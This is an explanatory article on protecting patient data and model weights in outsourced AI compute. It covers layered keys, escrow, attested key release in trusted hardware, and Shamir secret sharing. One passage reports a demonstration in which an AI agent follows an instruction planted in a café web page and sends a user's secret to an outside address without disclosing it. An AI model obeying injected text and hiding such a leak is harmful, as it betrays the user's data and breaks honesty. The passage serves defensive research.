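# Key management and escrow for confidential data in AI compute

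## What does a decryption key control in an AI compute agreement?

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into scrambled data (ciphertext) that nobody can unscramble without a secret number, the key. Key management means creating, storing, sharing, replacing and destroying keys. Key escrow means depositing a key, or part of one, with a third party under stated conditions. Both matter for artificial intelligence because the sensitive data, the capable model and the computers to run it often belong to three different organisations, and each has reasons to hide something from the other two. A contract can oblige them to keep secrets, and control of the keys adds a technical limit, because a party that has only ciphertext cannot read the data even if it breaks its promise.

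In a hypothetical case, a health ministry (the data owner) wants to run an AI model on its patient records. A developer (the model owner) has a suitable model but will not hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Neither has enough hardware, so they plan to use a foreign company's data centre abroad, with that company as the compute host. A fourth party, independent of the other three, has offered to act as key trustee. What the trustee should hold, if anything, is still undecided.

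The chip maker NVIDIA has published a reference design for a close commercial parallel, in which a model provider delivers an encrypted model into a customer's environment. The customer never gets the unencrypted weights, and the provider gets no customer data, outputs or telemetry unless the data owner allows it. The customer controls the environment in that design, whereas the ministry has an outsider running the machines and so has one more party to keep out.

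### What each party wants to hide

| Secret | Who guards it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Ministry | Developer, host, trustee, the host's government |
| Prompts and outputs | Ministry | Developer, host, trustee, the host's government |
| Original weights and model architecture | Developer | Ministry, host, trustee |
| Fine-tuned weights | Ministry and developer | Host, trustee and, in part, each other |

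Prompts and outputs need the same care as the records, because a question about a patient's medication can reveal the diagnosis. The host mostly wants to assure the other two parties that it cannot access their weights and data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper on running models under these conditions, describes this as a goal of the service provider.

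The last row, on fine-tuned weights, is awkward because the weights contain nearly all of the developer's work and may also contain traces of individual patients. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, in this case the ministry's records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the organisation that adapted a model may sometimes count as its owner, but that doesn't settle who should hold the key. The ministry could copy the model if it alone had the key, and the developer could probe the weights for patient data if it alone had the key. No default rule looks obviously right, so the parties have to agree on one before training starts.

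### Keys for data and keys for keys

In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts. The ministry can encrypt its records this way, but it must secretly send the key to anyone who is meant to read them. Public-key encryption uses a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt, and knowing the public key does not help anyone find the private one. Public-key encryption is slow on large files, so systems mostly use it to send short symmetric keys.

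A large enough quantum computer would break older public-key methods. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the US standards institute NIST is moving to replacements. The risk already matters for the ministry because someone can copy the ciphertext today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, and health records stay sensitive for decades. For the same reason, the European Data Protection Board, EDPB (2021), asks anyone relying on encryption to protect personal data abroad to choose encryption strong enough to last as long as the data must stay confidential.

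Large systems rarely use one key for everything. A data key encrypts the records themselves, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a NIST draft, work through a tree with three layers of keys. Applied to the ministry, let D be the data key, W the wrapping key, and P and S the public and private halves of a top-level pair. The ministry stores three things:

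```
C  = Encrypt(D, records)
D* = Wrap(W, D)
W* = Wrap(P, W)
```

To read the records, someone has to work back down from the top:

```
W       = Unwrap(S, W*)
D       = Unwrap(W, D*)
records = Decrypt(D, C)
```

C, D* and W* can all sit on the host's disks, but S must be kept elsewhere because anyone with all four can read the records. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points out that however many layers of encryption the ministry adds, one key at the top must remain in plaintext. Barker and Barker say that if the storage system does not protect that key, it should be kept offline, for instance in a safe that takes two people to open.

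The layers let the ministry grant access without encrypting the records again. To admit a second hospital agency, the ministry wraps D again for that agency, which means encrypting a few dozen bytes rather than terabytes of records. Withdrawing access is harder. The ministry can delete the agency's wrapped copy, but if the agency kept D itself, the ministry must encrypt the records again under a new data key. Even that doesn't protect records the agency has already decrypted and saved.

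A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. AWS states that the top-level keys in its key service never leave its HSMs unencrypted, so customers must send a request to the service to use one. AWS's *Generate data keys* explains that the service also returns a plaintext data key, which the customer uses outside the service and should remove from memory as soon as possible. The HSM therefore protects the top-level key, W, but not the records that the data key, D, unlocks, or D itself while a server is using it.

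### Why encrypted files don't keep the host out

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on disks and data moving across networks. Data in use is harder to protect because a model multiplies its inputs by its weights, and the processor needs the unencrypted numbers to do this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that inference (running a trained model) requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, would remove this requirement, but in June 2025 they judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs.

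Suppose the ministry sends C over an encrypted connection and the host keeps it on an encrypted disk. When the job starts, a program on the host's machine has to get D, decrypt the records and put them in memory next to the weights. On an ordinary server, an administrator who controls the operating system can read that memory and copy the patients' records, the developer's weights or D itself without breaking any encryption.

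In 2021, the European Data Protection Board drew the legal line in the same place. It accepted strong encryption as an effective safeguard for a backup stored abroad if the exporter keeps the keys, or if a trusted entity keeps them in Europe or in a country with equivalent protection. It could not envision any effective technical measure for a cloud provider that must process unencrypted data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers of access. It added that encrypting the connection and the disk is not enough when the recipient has the keys. The board left room for later technology that would serve the same purpose "without requiring access in the clear". Hardware that decrypts data out of the host's reach might qualify, but the wording leaves this unclear, and a ministry bound by EU law would need a legal opinion before relying on such hardware.

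That hardware is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The processor enforces the isolation and turns off debugging tools that could expose what the program is doing. Records and weights still exist as plaintext, but only inside the TEE. AI work usually runs on a separate accelerator chip, so the TEE has to extend to that chip too, and NVIDIA's design requires this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked protecting weights, code and data with such hardware fourth in importance among priorities for AI security.

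The ministry cannot see into a foreign data centre, so it needs attestation as evidence that a TEE is there. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a statement containing that fingerprint. The ministry or its key service can then compare the fingerprint with the approved version's before releasing D. A valid statement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless, since an approved program that leaks data would also pass. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the source code, and they warn that if one party alone builds the program, the others can't be sure what that party added.

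### Four powers that "holding the key" can mean

Reading the data requires both a key and the ciphertext, so a trustee with a copy of W but no files cannot read it alone, and neither can the host, which has the files but no key. Together they can read all of it, so the trustee's independence from the host matters more than its general reputation.

A second power is letting others read the data. Key services usually attach a policy to each key, and AWS lets customers specify separately who may manage a key and who may use it. This separation is limited because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, anyone who may edit the policy can in effect decrypt the data. In their example, an attacker takes over a model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and, with one simple edit, grants itself permission to decrypt them. I would not sign an agreement that specified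 who may read the data without also specifying who may edit the policy.

A party can have the power to refuse access without being able to read anything, for example when decryption needs its approval or its share of a split key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of particularly risky models keep the key service offline and connect it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. A refusal only blocks later requests, so a TEE that already has D can keep using it until it erases the key or shuts down. The power to refuse also gives its holder leverage, since a developer in a payment dispute could stop the ministry's service by withholding the key to the weights.

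The fourth power is recovering a lost key. Barker and Barker note that this may be needed for routine reasons, such as when a key has expired and left normal storage, a crash has corrupted it, or its owner is unavailable. They recommend backing up keys that encrypt stored data, but they forbid backups of some single-use private keys, which the parties can replace. Customers who outsource storage may still have to preserve their own keys. AWS, for example, makes customers who import their own key material responsible for its durability outside the service.

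Being able to recover a lost key matters most when there is no other copy of the data. The ministry presumably still has its original records and the developer its original weights, so losing either key would delay them. The fine-tuned weights may exist only in the data centre, in which case losing every copy of their key would mean losing the fine-tuning work. But someone could also use a recovery copy to read the data, so the parties have to protect it as carefully as the key in daily use.

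### Three meanings of escrow

People have used the word "escrow" inconsistently for decades. In *A Taxonomy for Key Recovery Encryption Systems*, Denning and Branstad (1997) compared thirty products and proposals and noted that some people used "key escrow" only for systems that store users' private keys, while others used it for key recovery in general. Their own definition covered access by users, company officers and government officials. For an AI compute agreement, it helps to separate three arrangements.

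One arrangement is a recovery copy. The trustee stores a spare key and returns it to the ministry if the ministry loses its own. The trustee has no role in daily operation, so the ministry can decrypt without asking it.

Escrow can also require a third party's consent. The trustee then takes part in every decryption, or at least in every release of a key to a new machine, so the ministry cannot proceed alone. The trustee can do this without revealing its secret. Denning and Branstad describe a 1993 proposal in which several agents jointly decrypt a message without releasing their individual parts of the key. This arrangement protects the ministry but also restrains it. If the trustee's office closes for a week, the service may stop.

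The third meaning is government access to encrypted data. The Clipper chip, a US design of the 1990s, had a recovery key programmed into each chip, and two government agencies each held half of that key. The international edition of Lotus Notes, a commercial product of the same period, used 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the US government could read them. The government then had to guess only the other 40 bits, which is about 17 million times less work than guessing all 64. The Open Group, an industry standards body, distinguishes such schemes from company key recovery by who sets the policy. In company key recovery, an enterprise sets the policy for its employees, while in government schemes, law enforcement imposes it on private citizens.

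An agreement between the ministry, the developer and the host therefore has to assign each of the four powers separately for the records, the original weights and the fine-tuned weights. A clause such as "The trustee holds the key in escrow" assigns none of them clearly. The recovery policy that Barker and Barker recommend is more useful because it covers, among other things, who may receive a key and under what conditions, who may change those conditions, and who is notified when someone recovers a key.

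The parties cannot settle state access among themselves, because their contract does not bind the host's government. The EDPB cites a US surveillance law under which a company's duty to hand over data may extend to the keys. It suggests that the recipient certify that no law or policy requires it to possess or surrender the key, and says exporters should usually insist on this clause. But the certification may be wrong, or the law may change after signing. The ministry is safer if the host never has a usable key to surrender. It should also check whether the law in the country where the trustee keeps its copy could require the trustee to surrender it.

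## How does a key holder decide which machine may receive the key?

The ministry's data key has to reach a machine in the host's building without the host being able to use the key. The usual solution is attested key release, in which a key-release service holds the key and sends it only after checking signed evidence about the hardware and software that will receive it. The service compares this evidence with written conditions, called the key-release policy, so anyone who can rewrite the policy can redirect the key.

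### The release sequence, step by step

NVIDIA's reference design for running a private model on a customer's machines shows the process in detail. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* dates its first production version to May 2026. The sequence governs a single key, the one that decrypts the developer's weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists twelve steps, which come down to these in the ministry's case:

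1. The developer packages the program that will run the model and signs the package.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy.
3. The host and the supplier of the TEE software register reference values, meaning the fingerprints and settings that an approved machine should report.
4. The host starts the program inside a TEE, which records fingerprints of the software it loads.
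5. Software in the TEE asks for the key and obtains a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
6. The TEE produces signed evidence covering the nonce, the processor, the accelerator chip (GPU), the operating system, the program and its settings.
7. The service checks the evidence against the reference values and the policy. If everything matches, it sends the key over a secure channel.
8. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

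The service rejects any evidence that lacks the nonce, a number it has just issued. This prevents replay, in which the host saves evidence from a machine that has not been altered, tampers with the machine and then submits the saved copy.

The fingerprints reveal altered software. If the host adds one line that copies prompts to a disk, the program's fingerprint no longer matches. The check also has to cover the operating system and the settings, because a host that could change those might access the data without changing the program.

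The verifier also checks the version of the firmware, the low-level code in the chips, because manufacturers sometimes find flaws in a TEE and fix them with an update. A machine with old firmware can produce genuine evidence and still be easy to break into. The verifier also refuses a machine if the manufacturer has revoked the certificates behind its evidence, or if the GPU is in an unapproved state. For example, a GPU can run with its memory protection off, which would expose the weights.

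The key still has to reach the TEE through the host. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the TEE therefore creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed evidence. The service encrypts the released key with that public key, so the host can forward the encrypted key but cannot decrypt it. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* requires the evidence to include such a public key.

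The parties can test the service with a harmless sample key before using a real one. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires that an approved machine receive the sample key. A machine must not receive it if someone has altered the program or launch settings, if GPU protection is off, if the certificates have expired or if the key-release service is down. The tests where the key should be refused are the informative ones, since a badly configured service also sends keys to approved machines. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, a manual for one version of the key-release software, describes a "Permissive" profile for development and testing that allows all requests. The ministry would want proof that this profile is switched off.

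### Who does what, and who is kept out

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties. These are the main ones, matched to the example:

| Role in the design | In the example | Controls | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Developer | Weights, program, policy for the weights' key | The customer's data stores, platform logs or infrastructure |
| Data owner | Ministry | Which data may enter, who may use the service, how long outputs are kept | Unencrypted weights and their keys |
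| Platform operator | Host | Machines, firmware, network, storage | Unencrypted weights, their keys, decrypted memory |
| TEE software provider | A supplier still to be chosen | Isolation software and attestation tools | Weights and the customer's data, unless a contract says otherwise |
| Key-release authority | Undecided | Reference values, key-release policy, set-up of the key service and HSM | Administration of the machines, by default |

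Under this division, different parties control the keys and the machines, and the trustee could serve as the authority. But NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* assigns the verifier and the key-release service to the model provider, which can operate them or hire someone who will. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the authority is therefore the developer or its contractor. That is reasonable for the weights, but it gives the ministry no say over where its records go.

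The host helps to register the reference values that the key service will later use to judge the host's own machines. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* also gives the platform operator and the TEE software provider control of the key service's configuration. This is less of a worry when the customer runs the platform. In the ministry's case, the host should be able to propose reference values, but somebody else should have to approve them.

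NVIDIA also lists threats that the design does not protect against, including a malicious program from the model provider, an application that logs its users' content, a compromised key-release administrator, and physical and other attacks on the TEE itself. In NVIDIA's setting, the data owner has a second defence against a malicious program because it controls which network connections may leave its environment. The ministry doesn't have this defence because the host runs the network, so it would have to rely on the host to stop the developer's program from sending patient records out of the building.

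### A policy for each secret

The ministry therefore needs a policy of its own, attached to its own key. Microsoft's cloud stores such policies as lists of claims and required values. A simplified pair for the example might look like this:

```
POLICY A: key to the original weights
Owner: developer
Release only if ALL of these hold:
  nonce                = number issued for this request
  processor_protection = on, debugging off
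  gpu_protection       = on
  firmware             = current approved version
  program_fingerprint  = 4f9c...
  remote_login         = disabled
Who may change this policy: developer

POLICY B: data key D for the patient records
Owner: ministry
Release only if ALL of these hold:
  every condition in policy A
  outgoing_connections = ministry's gateway and
                         the two key-release services
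  content_logging      = off
Who may change this policy: ministry, with the
                            trustee's approval
```

Both policies specify the same program fingerprint, so the weights and the records can be used together only in a program that both parties have approved. If the developer later approves a new version for its weights, that version cannot receive patient records until the ministry approves it too.

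A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the program is harmless, and the line about logging matters only if the program obeys the setting. People have to check both beforehand by reading the source code, which the developer may not want to show outsiders.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the program in the TEE be a generic loader that receives a model, runs it and returns the output. The model's weights and architecture arrive separately and encrypted, so the loader contains none of the developer's secrets and the developer can publish its source. To check that the running program matches the published source, the parties can use a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source into an identical program. The developer and the ministry each build the program and compare the results. If the build is not reproducible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the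 finished program with the source, or the parties can adopt a program that a third party has built and vouched for.

Reviewing a whole inference server would still be a lot of work. Anthropic's June 2025 research post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* proposes keeping the trusted loader small. Most of the server stays outside the protected part, where engineers can change it often without affecting confidentiality. The loader accepts only programs that an internal build server has signed after several engineers have reviewed them. This shortens the ministry's review, but the ministry would also need to know who controls that build server.

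NVIDIA asks for less by default. It expects parties to agree on signed packages, fingerprints, network paths and logging rules, usually without unrestricted access to each other's source code. It accepts that source review, an outside audit or a reproducible build may be necessary when the code handles regulated data. Patient records are clearly regulated data, so the ministry should insist on at least one of the three.

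### A working system with two-sided release

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built and tested a service in which the client and the model owner each verify the machine before releasing anything. TDX is Intel's technology for running a whole virtual machine as a TEE. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. The owner leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose scaled product the program adds to them:

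```
adapted weights = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A
```

Here r is the size of the small matrices' shared dimension, and α sets the strength of the adaptation. In these experiments, W₀ was public, the adapter (A and B) was the owner's secret, and the prompt was the client's secret.

Each party opens its own encrypted connection to the TEE and sends a fresh 32-byte nonce. The TEE answers with a signed statement, which Intel calls a Quote. Inside it is a hash (a short fingerprint) of several items, including the nonce, the session number, the party's role, the agreed workload, the record of how the machine started up and the public key of that very connection. Each party then applies its own test:

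```
release = signature on the Quote is valid
      AND hardware and firmware are allowed
      AND start-up record and program are allowed
      AND the hash matches this connection
```

The last condition prevents an attack that a nonce alone would not. The host could run a genuine TEE and an ordinary machine, let the client connect to the ordinary machine, and forward the client's nonce to the TEE. The client would then receive fresh, valid evidence but send its prompt to the ordinary machine. In Li and colleagues' design, the connection's private key never leaves the TEE, so a connection that ends on another machine fails the test.

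Their loader also guards against the host swapping a model file between the check and the load. The host could do this if a program verified the file's fingerprint on disk and then opened the file again to load it. The loader instead verifies the bytes in memory and passes those same bytes to the model software. In tests with deliberately mismatched adapter packages, it rejected all four kinds of mismatch for each of three models.

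The service ran on rented Google Cloud machines in Singapore. On one of them, both roles completed their checks in 144 sessions across 12 restarts. On another, an automatic system update changed three entries in the start-up record before a planned experiment. The verifier refused that machine before the owner had sent the adapter key, although the hardware and firmware were fully up to date and there had been no attack. This is good evidence that the check works, but it also means that a routine update can stop the service until both parties approve the update.

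The protection added about a quarter of a second per request with models of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the outputs were identical to those of the same model running without the extra steps in the same TEE. Running everything on an ordinary processor caused a longer delay, with the largest model taking 11 seconds per request on average. In a separate speed test, an NVIDIA GPU with its protection switched on generated text almost 37 times as fast as the processor. But Li and colleagues only attested the GPU in that test and didn't run the two-sided release on it. The ministry would need to run the two-sided release with a GPU, probably for a much larger model and with the base weights encrypted as well.

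### Where to put the key-release service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the service that holds the key to the weights. The most convenient is the developer's account with the cloud company that runs the model, since the large clouds already support attestation there. But the cloud company has physical and network access to that service and could bypass its policies. Putting the ministry's key there would give the cloud company back much of the access that encryption had removed.

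The developer can instead run the service on its own machine. This excludes the host, but the developer has to protect the keys, secure a connection over the internet and write software that checks attestation correctly. An error in the attestation check could let a malicious program pass as the approved one.

The key management service can also run inside the same TEE as the model, so that the key is generated there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret a RAND report on protecting weights as effectively requiring this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service may have to run continuously to keep its keys.

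They also warn that software rules alone would not stop an outside operator of the key service, such as the trustee, from decrypting the weights if it obtained the encrypted files.

Anthropic says that the decision about which environment to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver". It is exploring designs in which other parties validate the code and run independent key servers. This looks like the best starting point for the ministry and the developer. Each runs a key-release service for its own secret, so a corrupt administrator on one side cannot release the other side's key.

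#### Azure: one public key for many machines

In a cloud service with many customers, a customer cannot easily open a direct encrypted connection to one TEE if a load balancer decides which of many machines will answer. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, a technical post from September 2024, describes a key-release service that creates a key pair and publishes the public key, which customers use to encrypt their prompts. Any machine whose evidence satisfies the policy can obtain the private key, encrypted so that only that machine can decrypt it. The load balancers and other intermediate systems handle only ciphertext.

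Before sending a prompt, the customer's software can check evidence that the service generated the key securely and tied it to the current release policy. The machines must also prove that their system image and settings appear in a public, tamper-evident ledger. This stops Microsoft from quietly giving one customer different software from everyone else. Some OpenAI models use proprietary inference code that isn't open to inspection. For these, Microsoft may have to rely on restrictions around the program, such as limits on network and disk access, to show that the code doesn't leak data.

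In its 2026 documentation, Microsoft lists the service for Whisper, a speech-recognition model. The service is a useful precedent for the ministry, but it is not ready to host the developer's model.

#### CORDE: a key service that also keeps the log

AI agents may have to send some of a user's data to outside services, such as a search engine, to do their job. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a system built for this situation. Before any user data leaves the TEE, the inference program must record the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that the user can read. The ledger runs in a separate TEE and also holds the keys to stored conversations.

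The ledger releases an old conversation's key to a new machine only if the machine runs the approved program and is bound to that ledger. Without the second condition, the provider could run two ledgers with identical software, record disclosures in one and show users the other. Both would pass attestation, which identifies the software but not which copy holds the records. Each CORDE ledger therefore generates its own signing key inside its TEE, and users check that the machine serving them and the records they read are tied to the same signing key.

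A demonstration with invented data shows why approved software may not be enough. A user gave an agent a secret and told it not to send the secret to outside services. The agent then opened a café's web page containing a planted instruction, and it sent the secret to an outside address without mentioning this in its answer. The software was running as designed. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find a record of it in the ledger. Recording disclosures added 0.44% to the average task time across 723 benchmark tasks.

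If the ministry's model needs outside tools, policy B would have to allow more connections, and a log like this would then be worth having. For patient records, though, blocking connections is safer than finding out about them afterwards. CORDE's users also need to know the correct fingerprints and the ledger's public key, which the provider publishes. How users can trust what the provider publishes is outside the paper's scope, but Shiina and colleagues suggest a separate public log for it.

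### Whoever approves the software controls the key

A policy can have strict hardware requirements and still give its owner little control over which programs receive the key. One example in Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing* checks who signed the program but not the program's fingerprint. This is convenient because updates need no new approval. But the holder of the signing key can write a program that copies every record, sign it and receive the data key without anyone editing the policy. If policy B required the developer's signature instead of a fingerprint, the developer would control the ministry's key.

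Policies in this format also specify which authority is trusted to verify the evidence. In Microsoft's examples, this is its own attestation service, so a customer of its cloud would be relying on the host to verify the host's machines. Microsoft's key vault can accept results from other attestation services that follow the same format. The ministry should use one of those services or verify the evidence itself.

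Somebody must be able to change the list of approved programs quickly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone starts an old version of the program with a known flaw and uses the flaw to take over the TEE. If the policy still lists that version, the service sends it the key.

Microsoft lets its administrators change the release policy and records every change in the public ledger. It argues that a service with many users cannot wait for all of them to approve an urgent security repair. Outside auditors can examine the whole history and hold the administrators to account, which may deter abuse but cannot undo a leak. The ministry's project has only a few parties, so it can realistically ask all of them for consent in advance.

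*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a stricter rule. Its key service, which runs in TEEs, releases keys only to software that an access policy authorised at the time of upload. Software authorised only by a later policy therefore cannot decrypt data uploaded under an earlier one. The user's device also requires both the policy and the key service's software to appear in a public log. The ministry could do the same by tying each wrapped copy of D to a fixed list of programs. When it approved a new program, it would wrap D again under a new policy.

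Another approach takes control of the list away from any single administrator. In *Dstack* (2025), a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) governs the key service, whose software must match a fingerprint recorded there. This makes secret changes difficult, but whoever controls the contract can still make changes. If only a few known organisations are involved, a rule requiring two signatures would probably do the same job more simply.

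Such a rule should require the key's owner and one other party to approve adding a program to the list, as in policy B, because an addition can expose data. It should let a single party remove a program when a flaw comes to light, since a removal only stops future releases of the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for a record of who shut off key release, why, what the shutoff affected and how the parties will approve a restart.

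If the key service is ordinary software on the ministry's server, an administrator with full control of that server can ignore the two-signature rule and take the key. Running the service in a TEE helps, provided someone outside the ministry checks its attestation. This weakness may not matter much for the patient records, since the ministry can read them anyway, but it matters a great deal for the fine-tuned weights. The ministry and the developer both have a claim to the weights, and any service that stores the whole key gives its operator a chance to take it.

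## How can a key be split so that no party can decrypt alone?

If neither the ministry nor the developer will let the other have the whole key to the fine-tuned weights, each can hold a part of it. Secret sharing divides a key so that a party with too few parts to reconstruct it learns nothing about it, however much computing power it has. Cutting the key in two is less secure, because someone with half of a 128-bit key has only 64 bits left to guess, which is feasible with enough computers.

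### An XOR split needs every share

The simplest method uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The software that splits the key draws a random string of the same length and XORs it with the key. Here is the calculation for a four-bit key (real ones usually have 128 or 256 bits):

```
key                            0 1 1 1
random string   (ministry)     1 0 1 0
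key XOR random  (developer)    1 1 0 1
```

XORing the two shares gives the key, 0111, again. The ministry's share is just random bits. The developer's share was computed from the key, but the developer can't use it to rule out any of the sixteen possible keys, even with a quantum computer. For each key, exactly one random string would have produced 1101, and all sixteen strings were equally likely.

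For a larger group, the software generates a random string for every holder but one, and the last holder gets the XOR of the key and all those strings. Recovering the key requires every share, so if one is lost, the key can't be recovered.

Even experts lose keys this way. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for people who design such schemes, split the key material for its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three to count the votes. One trustee irretrievably lost a private key, and the association had to annul the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The IACR held the vote again from 21 November to 20 December and now requires only two of the three trustees (IACR, 2025). Repeating an election costs fairly little compared with repeating the fine-tuning.

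### Shamir's scheme needs only some of the shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them, but no fewer, can open. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution gives each holder one number, no longer than the secret.

To let any two holders recover the secret, the scheme uses a straight line. Two points determine a line, but infinitely many lines pass through one point. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, the slope is random, and each holder gets the height at a different x. Suppose the secret is 7 and the slope is 5. Arithmetic is modulo 17, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, with 17 becoming 0 and 22 becoming 5.

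```
f(x) = 7 + 5x   (mod 17)

holder 1:  f(1) = 12
holder 2:  f(2) = 17 = 0
holder 3:  f(3) = 22 = 5
```

Suppose holder 2 is unavailable. Holders 1 and 3 can find the slope from their two points and follow the line back to x = 0:

```
slope  = (5 - 12) / (3 - 1) = -7 / 2 = 10 / 2 = 5   (mod 17)
secret = 12 - 5 × 1 = 7
```

The −7 turns into 10 because 10 is 7 short of 17.

Holder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If it were 1, the slope would be 11, and if it were 16, the slope would be 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely, so holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from the share. This works only because the arithmetic wraps around. With ordinary whole numbers and an upward slope, someone holding a share of 12 would know that the secret was below 12.

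For a t-of-n rule, the software replaces the line with a curve that has t − 1 random coefficients, because it takes t points to determine that curve. A parabola, for example, requires three holders. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number larger than the key, or split the key into blocks and share each block separately.

The basic scheme assumes that holders report their shares honestly. If holder 3 reports 6 instead of 5, the calculation gives 15, with no sign that the answer is wrong or who caused the error. Practical versions therefore add commitments, which are published values that bind each holder to a share without revealing it. Others can then check the share when its holder uses it.

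### Creating a key that nobody has seen

Whoever chooses the line, called the dealer, knows the secret. The ministry can safely act as dealer for the key to its own records. For the fine-tuned weights, a dealer from either side could keep a copy of the key, which would make the split pointless.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each party draws its own random line and sends every holder one point on it. The holders add up the points they receive, and the sums lie on a new line that nobody chose. With suitable numbers, three parties arrive at the same shares as before:

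| Party | Its own line | To holder 1 | To holder 2 | To holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 + 8x | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 + 12x | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Sum (mod 17) | 7 + 5x | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The key is 3 + 10 + 11 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17, but no one computes this sum. Party 1 knows its own 3 and one point on each of the other two lines, and it can't learn anything about the 10 or the 11 from those points.

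A dishonest party could send points that don't lie on a single line, and different pairs of holders would later recover different keys. *Pivot* (2026) describes a protocol in which each party publishes commitments to its coefficients. The others check their points against these commitments and exclude any party whose points fail. The parties also compute a public key that matches the shared private key. The training program could encrypt the data key for the finished weights to that public key, so that the weights would be under joint control as soon as they left the TEE.

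### Refreshing shares

A thief who steals one share this year and another in three years' time has two shares, and under a 2-of-3 rule that is enough. Shamir pointed out that the holders can change their shares without changing the secret, so that stolen shares no longer add up. They add a random line that passes through zero at x = 0. If that line is 4x, the holders add 4, 8 and 12:

```
old shares:   12    0    5     on the line 7 + 5x
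new shares:   16    8    0     on the line 7 + 9x
```

Any two new shares still give 7, but a thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one would get 1. The thief cannot correct the error without knowing the line that the holders added, so the holders should generate that line jointly, as they did the key, and then delete their old shares.

Refreshing also helps when a trustee leaves. The remaining holders refresh their shares among themselves, and the departing trustee's share no longer works with theirs. Because refreshing doesn't change the key itself, it doesn't help if a thief steals enough shares between two refreshes or has already recovered the key. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), a paper on splitting a post-quantum signature key, sketches this kind of refresh but leaves open how to keep the service running during the change and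 how the parties agree on which shares are current.

### Decrypting without putting the key together

Shamir's paper describes a hypothetical company whose cheques must be approved by three executives. Each executive inserts a card holding a share of the signing key into a machine, which rebuilds the key from the shares, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Before the key is destroyed, a program hidden in the machine could copy it and use the copy to sign anything from then on.

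Threshold decryption avoids that moment. Several public-key systems decrypt by raising a number from the ciphertext, R, to a secret power. If the private key is 7, the reader needs R⁷. When holders 1 and 3 take part, the recovery formula multiplies their shares by fixed weights, 10 and 8, and adds the results to get the key. In threshold decryption each holder applies its weighted share to R and sends only the outcome:

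```
holder 1:   12 × 10 = 120 = 1  (mod 17)    sends R^1
holder 3:    5 ×  8 =  40 = 6  (mod 17)    sends R^6
combined:   R^1 × R^6 = R^7
```

With R = 79 and results reduced modulo 103, powers of 79 repeat every 17 steps. The holders send 79 and 72, whose product modulo 103 is 23, the same as 79⁷. Anyone could work back from 72 to the exponent 6 with numbers this small, but no one knows how to do so on an ordinary computer with numbers of realistic size, so the holders can answer repeated requests without giving away their shares. *Thetacrypt* (2025) presents a software service for such schemes and singles out non-interactive ones, in which the holders don't have to talk to each other to decrypt, as especially practical.

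The key that a split key unwraps still needs protecting. In the ministry's tree of keys, the parties would split S, the top private key, and use their shares to unwrap W, which unwraps the data key D. Whoever multiplies the partial results together gets W, so that step has to happen inside the TEE, and each co-holder should encrypt its contribution to that TEE after checking its attestation. S is then never assembled anywhere, but the TEE holds W, D and the decrypted records. A leak from one TEE therefore exposes only the data under those lower keys. If each batch of records has a new W, a thief would have to get past the co-holders again to read the next batch. Threshold homomorphic encryption goes further by keeping the data encrypted during the calculation. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), every site keeps its own share and has to contribute before anyone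 can read the result.

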